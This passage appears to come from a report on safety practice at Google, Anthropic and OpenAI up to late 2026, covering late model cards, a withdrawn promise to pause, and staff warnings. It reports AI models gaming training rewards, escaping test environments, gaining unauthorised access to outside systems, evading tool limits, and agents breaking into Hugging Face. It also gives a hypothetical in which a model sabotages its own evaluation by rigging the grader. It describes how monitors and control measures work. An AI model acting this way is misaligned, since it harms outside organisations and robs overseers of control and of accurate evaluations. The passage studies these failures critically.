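A Google employee working on AI told Fortune (2023) in February that the company had accelerated its projects and was "trying to respond super quickly".

Some Google employees told Bloomberg that the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than rival chatbots. One employee who had tested Bard told Vox that it was "definitely more dull", as quoted by Smithsonian Magazine. The employee said it would make false statements but did not behave erratically. This was an advantage after Microsoft's trouble with Sydney the month before.

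The two groups of employees were using different standards. Bard looked cautious compared with Sydney, but Google had kept Meena from the public in 2020, before it had to compete with ChatGPT. Jan Leike had warned OpenAI's board that competitors would learn from OpenAI to deploy faster, and Google's behaviour after ChatGPT is consistent with his warning. But nothing in the reporting suggests that Bard's reviewers had lowered their own standard to match.

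Other ethics staff told Bloomberg that they had orders not to obstruct or try to kill the new AI products, and that speaking up had become futile. Google had also introduced community guidelines for mailing lists and internal channels where people used to voice doubts. It cited toxicity, but several employees thought the purpose was to police what they said. If they were right, outsiders can't infer from fewer complaints in later years that staff had become more comfortable with Google's launches.

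Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was still investing in the teams that worked on it. At least three members of the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programs, had lost their jobs in January in layoffs that affected about 12,000 people across Google and its parent company.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives without a card

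By 2025 Google had made the public promises at the White House and in Seoul. Its Google DeepMind division, which develops the Gemini models, also had a written policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024.

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025) that the card still had not appeared, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming".

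| Date in 2025 | What Google published or disclosed | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled experimental, with no card | 0 |
| 16 April | A first card, with a brief section on safety | 22 |
| 28 April | A longer card, with results from specific tests for severe risks | 34 |
| 9 May | An update covering a revised version of the model | 45 |
| Late June | A fuller technical report | 88 to 97 |
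| By 29 August | The names of four outside testers, in reply to TIME | 157 |

The dates up to 28 April come from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, and match the press reports. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes the first card as six pages long, whereas TIME reports eight. The range of days for the technical report assumes that "late June" means the last ten days of the month. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) states that this report came months after the full version of the model. But Google was still calling the model a preview on 9 May, so the report can't have come more than 52 days after the full version. The three months run from the first public release.

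OpenAI had taken even longer than Google to publish a card for GPT-4o. TIME reports that OpenAI took 22 days, the same as Google, to publish one for Deep Research, a tool it released in February 2025.

### Google's defence

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because the model was an "experimental" release. Under this approach, Google lets a limited number of people use a model, improves it based on their feedback, and publishes the card when it launches the finished version. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) notes that Google's rivals do this differently, and that Google also keeps some of its safety findings for a separate audit.

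The argument has some merit, because a card for an unfinished model may soon be out of date. Google revised Gemini 2.5 Pro within six weeks, and the new version scored higher on one programming test and lower on a mathematics test.

But the release was not limited for long. Days before Doshi's remarks, Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, writing that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". Google published the first card on 16 April for what it called Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which PauseAI says was essentially the same model as the experimental one. Google supports this in a footnote to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which explains that the model it had earlier identified as the preview was the experimental version of 25 March. The model had apparently not changed by the time the card appeared, so Google could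 have published the same card on the first day, provided it had the results by then.

A Google spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the model had undergone "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release. Doshi also said that the safety tests were done and that the model card would describe them. If so, Google was late in disclosing the tests but did not bypass or compress the review.

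In August, the company also told TIME that outside organisations had been given access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, namely Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute received the model only after 25 March, too late for its findings to influence the first public release. Google did not yet consider the model a finished product, so by its standards the institute may still have received it in time. TIME does not report when the other three received it.

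Finally, Google said it publishes a detailed technical report once for each family of models, after general availability, when it offers a finished version to all its customers. Under this written policy, people start using a model before Google reports on it in full. A company might well adopt such a policy because it had come to see late disclosure as normal, but it might also do so because one thorough report on a finished family is more useful than several hurried ones. There is no evidence on whether Google adopted the policy before or after it began to publish late.

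### Whether a preview counts as a release

Google's promise to the White House to publish reports applied to models beyond the existing frontier. Gemini 2.5 Pro qualified by Google's own account of the benchmarks, and Nolan and Kahn also thought it almost certainly did. The promise has no exception for previews or experiments, and it is hard to argue that a model anyone can use for free isn't public. Google also agreed to a G7 code of conduct in October 2023, in which companies promise to report publicly on what their advanced systems can and can't do.

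The Seoul commitments let a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company should still share the details it can't publish with its home government. Neither exception applies just because a model is unfinished, and Google did not claim that the card was secret; it published one three weeks later.

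The lack of a deadline helps Google, because a model card published 22 days after release can satisfy the wording even if it defeats the purpose. Google could also argue that it had not yet "deployed" an experimental model in the sense of the Seoul commitments, but it had little need to, because it said it had done the tests before release.

PauseAI's most specific accusation concerns a different promise, to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" help to assess a model's risks. Google did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked in April whether British or American government testers had examined the model. It mentioned unnamed "third-party external testers" in the card of 28 April and gave TIME four names in August. The words "if at all" mean that a company may answer that no outsider was involved, but it must still answer. By this reading, Google failed to keep the promise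 for several months, although PauseAI goes too far in suggesting that the promise requires every tester's name.

### What the card shows about the tests

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the first card "meager". He suggested two explanations for the delay and the lack of red-teaming results. Google might not have finished its safety tests before releasing the model, or even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all its users. Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

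The second explanation is close to what Google said about technical reports. Bankston inferred the first from the absence of results, which is weak evidence because a company can finish a test and be slow to write it up.

Still, neither Google's statement nor the model card gives dates for Google's severe-risk tests under its Frontier Safety Framework. These tests cover weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, and a model's ability to deceive the people overseeing it. The statement mentioned development evaluations, which staff run during and after training, and assurance evaluations, which employees outside the development team run. In the card, Google treats the severe-risk tests as separate from these. Doshi's remark about safety tests may have included the severe-risk tests, but it was too general to tell.

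Google's framework may not have required it to finish these tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. For each danger, Google defines a critical level of ability and sets an alert threshold well below it. It tests at regular intervals and when a model's abilities jump exceptionally. If a model scores below the alert threshold, Google assumes that the models it develops before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. Google wrote that its results for Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

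Relying on an earlier model's results carries some of the risk of drift seen at NASA, but Google compares each result with a fixed level, not just with the previous model. If Google keeps to that level, a series of small increases will eventually trigger the alert. The method works only if progress is gradual enough that no model goes from below the alert level to above the critical level between two rounds of testing.

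Gemini 2.5 Pro set off one alert, for help with cyberattacks. On Google's most realistic set of hacking problems, the March version solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 that would challenge an experienced professional. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level, at which it would make a serious attack at least ten times cheaper. Because a new version might reach that level within months, Google began testing more often and sped up its work on protections.

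The safety margin worked as Google intended, and nothing in the published scores suggests that the release was reckless. But Google published detailed results on the model's hacking abilities only after people had been using it for more than a month. That alert could have helped a company using Gemini judge in March whether criminals might soon get more help from the model.

The results for weapons are less complete. Google reported only its internal tests and concluded that the model gave detailed information about biological, radiological and nuclear subjects without consistently helping at the hardest stages. For chemical weapons, Google left open-ended expert assessment to the outside testers, and the card doesn't include their findings.

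Google's procedure looks stronger than in 2023 in one respect. According to the card, Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the assurance results and made the release decisions. In Gennai's view, the two people who assessed Bard were not supposed to recommend for or against a launch. But Google doesn't list the council's members in the card or report whether any of them had doubts.

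### The lawmakers' letter

Outside criticism continued after the longer card appeared. On 29 August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. They did so in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the division's chief executive. PauseAI, which organised the letter, had also protested outside the division's London office over the same delay. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and other members of both houses of Parliament, as well as members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Three more names have since been added to the online list.

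They rejected Google's main argument, writing that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever its label. They asked Google to adopt that definition, to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models, and to state for each release which governments and independent organisations had tested it and when.

These requests address the weaknesses in the commitments better than the accusation does. A fixed date would let readers tell whether a card was late, and a definition of deployment would prevent a company from postponing the date by calling a model a preview. The letter overstates the delay, saying that the first card appeared "a month later" when PauseAI's own timeline puts it at 22 days.

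Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". It also named the outside testers, which was part of what the politicians wanted. Neither TIME nor Nolan reports that Google accepted the politicians' definition or promised a timetable.

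Hassabis later went further than the letter on one point, calling in July 2026 for an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a body could make some of the testing decisions that Google now makes itself, but his proposal is not evidence of how promptly Google has published its own results.

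### Whether lateness became the practice

One late card is weak evidence that Google had come to regard lateness as normal. The releases of Gemini 3, 3.1 and 4 are a better test, but the Fortune and TIME articles and the lawmakers' letter came too early to show whether Google published those cards on time. Checking would require comparing each card's date with the first day the public could use the model, including under an experimental label. A short card on that day would correct the most obvious fault of March 2025, but it might not include the tests for severe risks, which for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 12 days after the first card.

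Google showed one early sign of improvement when it updated the card for the revised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9 May, three days after the date in that version's name. But it was adding to an existing card and did not repeat every test. It reran some of the hacking problems and checked the new version for child safety, but relied on the March results for most of the other severe risks.

There is much less evidence of how staff reacted to Gemini 2.5 Pro than to Bard. Before Bard's launch in 2023, employees objected in writing. Thousands of colleagues saw one of the objections, and two reviewers recorded theirs in a formal assessment. The only Google employees quoted in the accounts of Gemini 2.5 Pro are Doshi and company spokespeople, who defended the release. Those accounts include no tester's or reviewer's view of the late model card.

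Their absence could mean that they had stopped expecting a card on release day. It could equally mean that they had finished the tests, were satisfied with the results and saw the card as another department's paperwork. Or they may have objected in private after seeing what happened to the objections to Bard.

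## Anthropic: self-reported lapses, hurried evaluations and a withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presents itself as the most cautious of the large developers. It has supplied most of the public evidence about its own lapses. That evidence is detailed but one-sided, because Anthropic chose what to report and judged how much each lapse mattered.

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's framework. Under the policy, if a model reached a given level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards ready, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). A model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a biological weapon, for example, needed ASL-3, which includes measures against misuse and stronger protection against theft of the model. The original text,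 as quoted by PC Gamer, said that if Anthropic couldn't get the safeguards ready in time, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

### Three days late

After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed the policy. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports a small number of lapses. Staff finished one set of evaluations three days late and were unsure how or where to record changes to some provisional tests. In other tests, they might have got slightly better results from the model with standard techniques, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

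Anthropic concluded that all these lapses posed minimal risk. Staff had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, the new tests were more accurate than the provisional ones, and the models still scored well short of the dangerous thresholds.

Staff let the deadline slip and kept working on the tests, which is almost the opposite of compressing a review. The weak techniques matter more, because testers who don't bring out a model's full abilities underestimate it, and the decision about safeguards depends on their estimate. A slight underestimate mattered little in 2024, when Anthropic's models were far from the thresholds, but by 2026 they were no longer far from them.

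Anthropic said it had learned that it needed better tracking of compliance and more flexible rules, and it created a new post, head of responsible scaling, to coordinate the work. It also changed how often it had to run a full assessment, and stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. Staff would instead have to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. Anthropic had a sensible reason, which was that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve them beforehand, but making such an argument is easier than passing a test set a year earlier. This is a mild case of a company loosening a rule after missing it. Still, Anthropic looked for and published a delay of only three days, which suggests that its staff had not grown used to missing their own deadlines.

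### A model that helped repair its own tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), specialist teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, and a separate internal team criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the decision. Staff tested several versions of the model, including some without safety training, and used the highest score any version reached. Nothing in the card suggests that the company skipped a step.

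But Anthropic also disclosed that staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, to analyse the results and to fix problems "under time pressure". It warned that with development schedules still compressed, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

This weakens a review even when everyone follows the procedure. Suppose the program that grades answers crashes on very long ones the night before a deadline. An engineer asks the model for a fix, and the fix stops the crashes by making the grader skip long answers, which makes the model's score too low. The internal critics, the officer and the chief executive all rely on that score. An ordinary bug is enough to cause this, but a model trying to hide its abilities could also do it deliberately. An engineer could catch either problem by reading the change line by line, but the team was short of time.

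Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6. It said its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals. The second reason is partly circular, since some of the evidence came from tests that the model had helped to repair. Outside testing by the UK's AI Security Institute reduces this circularity. Neither of Anthropic's reasons rules out an ordinary bug in the model's repairs.

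The decision was also closer than in 2024, so a slight underestimate of the model's abilities could now change the outcome. A model would cross one threshold if it could entirely replace a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. Opus 4.6's scores had roughly reached the point where Anthropic could no longer easily rule this out, so the company relied instead on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could do the whole job with current or near-future tools, though some thought it might already be close if someone built powerful enough software around it. In one automated test, an experimental setup of this kind more than doubled the score of Anthropic's standard setup.

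Anthropic supplemented the survey with a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Its policy would have required such a report if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic published it on 10 February, a few days after the launch, so people were using the model before outsiders could read the report.

The policy had no formal threshold for cyberattacks at any level. Opus 4.6 had scored about 100% on one of Anthropic's main hacking tests, and Anthropic wrote that its current benchmarks could no longer track progress in this area. Five months later, its models caused problems involving hacking.

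The disclosure about time pressure is unusually candid, but Anthropic doesn't say how many days the testers had or which results the hurried repairs affected. Candour also doesn't rule out drift, since NASA's engineers recorded the damage to the O-rings before they accepted it.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also interprets the earlier policy as a commitment to pause.

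Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons risks that ASL-3 already covered. For more dangerous models, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely, but writes that it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

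Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and it will delay until its own protection is at least as good.

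Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, so Anthropic is free to continue when a company would feel the most pressure to cut a review short. Similarly, under OpenAI's 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's condition can apply earlier, because a rival only has to be close behind.

Other parts of the new policy are stricter. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. Most staff can read the full risk reports. They can also report breaches anonymously to more than one person, and the Board receives a quarterly summary of these complaints. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has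 followed its main procedures. An Anthropic employee therefore has better ways to complain about a broken rule than the employee who stopped McCauley at OpenAI in 2022 had, but Anthropic has dropped one of the most important rules.

### Whether Anthropic could have kept its promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the new policy. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, so it had trouble convincing others that the danger was real. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and no company could meet the highest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the security needed against the most capable states "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, the company also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective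 regulation.

If Anthropic is right about those safeguards, the old promise would eventually have meant pausing indefinitely while other developers continued. The least careful developers would then have set the pace, and Anthropic would have lost the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company could have avoided this by quietly defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. It said this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy, and instead announced that it was dropping the promise.

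*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reported that many people who follow the company closely saw the withdrawal of the promise to pause as a broken commitment, and that some now considered every developer's safety promises worthless. The timing supports the critics. Anthropic made the promise when its models were far from the higher thresholds and the promise was easy to keep. It withdrew the promise weeks after Opus 4.6 had come close to one of those thresholds.

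Anthropic's experience also weakens its case. The company says its old policy led it to develop better filters against weapons misuse, because staff had to treat safeguards as launch requirements. Under the new policy, many of its future safety plans are public goals that it will grade itself on and that it describes as "not hard commitments". If strict requirements led to better safeguards, these goals may be less effective.

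Anthropic was probably right that it could not promise to meet the highest level of security alone, but that did not require it to drop the promise to stop. A company can always stop by itself, and Anthropic was unwilling to accept the consequences of doing so while others went ahead. This was a choice about competition, made openly and with reasons, unlike the unnoticed change that Vaughan found at NASA. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so by its account it changed the rule before it had begun to ignore it. But someone who joined the company in 2027 would never have worked under the old promise, and might not see going ahead in a close race as a departure from past policy.

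By July, Anthropic had revised the policy again, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

### What Anthropic halted in 2026

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests used an outside firm's environment, which had been misconfigured and left connected to the internet. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them. On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, tested without its usual safeguards, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. In all of these cases, the harm came from running tests rather than from skipping them.

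Anthropic described its response on 31 August in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), along with several earlier halts.

| When in 2026 | What Anthropic stopped or reversed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| February | Threw away part of the training of Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards | Three days of training lost |
| April | Changes to its main training environments | About a month |
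| Spring | Work on most new product features, with about 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | Until early summer for most teams |
| After the July incidents | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| After the July incidents | Its own cybersecurity tests of such models | Briefly |
| After the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |

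A training environment pairs a practice task with a program that rewards the model for success. If the program is flawed, the model can earn the reward by cheating, and may learn to cheat elsewhere. By spring, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than it could check them. During the April freeze, it found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. To see what such flaws can do, it later trained a model on 80 environments it knew allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

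This is a compressed review at an earlier stage than those at OpenAI. The number of things to check grew faster than the number of people checking them. Anthropic stopped to rebuild the system months before the July incidents, which is good evidence that it still regarded the backlog as a failure.

Anthropic also admitted that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. It doesn't say how often this happened or why, but people who see many warnings and no accidents can easily stop believing the warnings. The company traced the July incidents partly to two faults in its models that it had described in earlier system cards: a tendency to reason their way past inconvenient evidence and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. This is the closest parallel to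 the Challenger O-rings in anything Anthropic has published, because the company had seen the faults, recorded them and kept releasing models. In September, Anthropic conceded that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported four more kinds of misbehaviour, which the company considered much less severe. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Some cases involved websites of American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders cannot easily check this because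 it did not name the organisations.

Anthropic announced its largest delay on 30 November, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said it would postpone its next generation of models by at least six weeks. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company moved the start of training from November to January so that it could first improve its security and alignment standards, and Amodei said no incident or well-founded concern had prompted the decision. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

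Anthropic still delayed the release after withdrawing its promise to pause, and it did not say its policy required the delay. The company was under pressure, however. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been the company's closest allies. Six days earlier, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) had reported alarm among staff. The delay also cost Anthropic little, at least at first, since its shares rose 8%.

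### Why Sharma and Coxon left

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, published his resignation letter on 9 February 2026, days after the launch of Opus 4.6. He wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had often seen how hard it was for people at the company to act on their values, and that they constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no examples of that pressure, which could include hurried reviews.

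Jacob Coxon, another researcher, left in September and warned that AI could kill all humans, according to NDTV. His warning is about what the technology may become, and even a complete, on-time review of each model would not address it.

Many employees who stayed had a similar concern, and by the end of August they and some of Anthropic's senior leaders had signed a letter calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI development. At OpenAI, by contrast, the safety staff who wanted more time for GPT-4o had to ask their managers for it. But a call for coordination doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down alone, and the company had already declined to promise that in version 3.0.

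## OpenAI in 2026: staff warnings set aside, then releases held back

In the earlier disputes, OpenAI staff complained that the company had tested a model too briefly before releasing it. In 2026, two employees warned that the tests themselves were unsafe because OpenAI was not monitoring the models closely enough during them. Executives told them that the tests had to move quickly. Months later, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a test. OpenAI then paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

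### The emails about monitoring

The New York Times published the two employees' story soon after OpenAI shelved that model on 28 September. In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report that the employees had emailed top executives to say OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during capability tests. A monitor, often another AI model, watches the model under test and raises an alarm if that model does something it shouldn't. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures afterwards.

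The reporters read messages in which the employees explained their concern. The article does not say clearly whether the reporters also read the executives' reply or heard about it from the employees. The only sources for what happened next are the employees, who spoke without permission and whom the Times does not name. They said colleagues had raised concerns about testing for months, and the Times saw messages in which staff asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. The employees said the company brushed these questions aside or acted on them too slowly each time. The headline's "ignored" is too strong if the company acted on some of them, even slowly. The executives also replied to the emails and gave a reason for not doing what the employees wanted.

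The Times does not identify those executives. Its sources said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. That doesn't show that either of them wrote the answer. The Times also disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He added that it had slowed some AI development and recognised "a need to move faster" in improving its security. The article quotes no denial that the exchange took place.

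Outsiders who reported security flaws described a similar reception. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared Slack channel that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy nonprofit, said his team's report of a serious flaw languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. These cases concern ordinary computer security, not the review of models, but they suggest that OpenAI could have an official channel for warnings and still fail to act on them.

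Of the episodes at OpenAI, this one comes closest to knowingly overriding a safety warning. The warning reached people who could act on it, and the reason they gave for setting it aside was the release date, not the risk. They may still have thought the risk was small. OpenAI ran such tests in closed computing environments, and an executive who trusted those environments could have seen monitoring as an optional step that took time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI later concluded that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models. The company learned this from the events of July.

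### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to, and they were active there for about two and a half days.

The Times places the emails before the break-in, but it does not show that the missing monitoring caused it or identify the tests that worried the employees. Closer monitoring would probably have shortened the July attack but might not have prevented it, because a monitor alerts staff that a model is getting out but doesn't stop it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the last recorded activity, and OpenAI announced its own part five days later. When another OpenAI model got out in September, after the company had strengthened its monitoring, staff had an alert within minutes.

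California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. His main claims are that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards they needed and misled the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). Bonta called the break-in "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. In June, for instance, OpenAI models allegedly reached non-public data on Australian government websites, according to the complaint (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*).

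The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The larger number does not mean that agents carried out 80 successful attacks.

The published accounts don't date most of the 80 cases, and OpenAI found some instances of unauthorised internet access only when it went back through its records in September. If most of the cases came before July and staff knew about them, they would resemble the damaged O-rings. But staff can't have got used to cases they hadn't noticed. With too little monitoring, OpenAI may have seen no such cases and taken that for success.

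No court has ruled on any of this, and Bonta has an interest in making the company look bad. Pusateri replied that the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer had found. He has a point, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Times that it was partly "an OpenAI-specific problem", but that the other companies were not much better.

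OpenAI also said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, including technical reports and independent ones. But *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

The fines would probably be small. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

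### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a clause

Five months before the break-in, an outside group had accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against this general kind of danger, a model acting against its developer's wishes. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and as a precaution treated it as High for cyberattacks, which it had not done for any earlier launch. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI releases a High model only after sufficiently reducing the associated risks.

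The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without protections against misalignment that the framework required, Fortune reported at the time. Such protections guard against harmful acts that nobody asked the model to carry out, unlike filters that stop criminals from using it.

The claim had legal weight because California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that broke its own framework could therefore be breaking the law, which had not been true in the earlier episodes. In its document on complying with the act, OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

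OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It interpreted the clause as requiring the extra protections only when a model combined High hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and explained its intention in the model's safety report.

This reading is reasonable, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour can do less damage unsupervised than one that can work for days. However, OpenAI wrote the clause, interpreted it, and judged whether the model met it. It also clarified the meaning when it had a model ready to launch, as a company bending a rule to allow a release would do, so the timing is awkward even if the explanation is honest.

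By July, OpenAI's agents could keep up an attack for days, so the combination was no longer hypothetical. But those agents ran on later models, and their behaviour doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could do the same. In November, California sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws over agents that escaped during testing, but the lawsuit leaves the dispute unresolved.

### Robinson's account of the launch routine

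In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* gives his title as Safety Transparency Lead. He resigned, and on 3 October the Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

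Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. He calls this trial and error, and concludes that "the time for trial and error is over". He writes that it "guarantees periodic failures", in a passage quoted by Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). In his view, the failures grow as the systems become more capable, and an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single nuclear meltdown. Even without such a loss of control, he thinks swarms of agents could act without human permission, and he cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of what a fast-moving culture produces.

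He thinks better rules would not be enough. "We need to talk about culture," he writes in an extract published by People Matters. He describes a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" and so takes less care than he thinks necessary. He argues that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence do not easily show the humility needed to handle dangerous technology.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which plan slowly and have several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not lead to a disaster. By that standard, a release could not depend on one hurried test or one monitor. He also wants new science on controlling systems that act on their own, because he believes models are gaining capabilities faster than researchers are learning to align them.

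An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". The spokesperson added that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and OpenAI had already done both by then.

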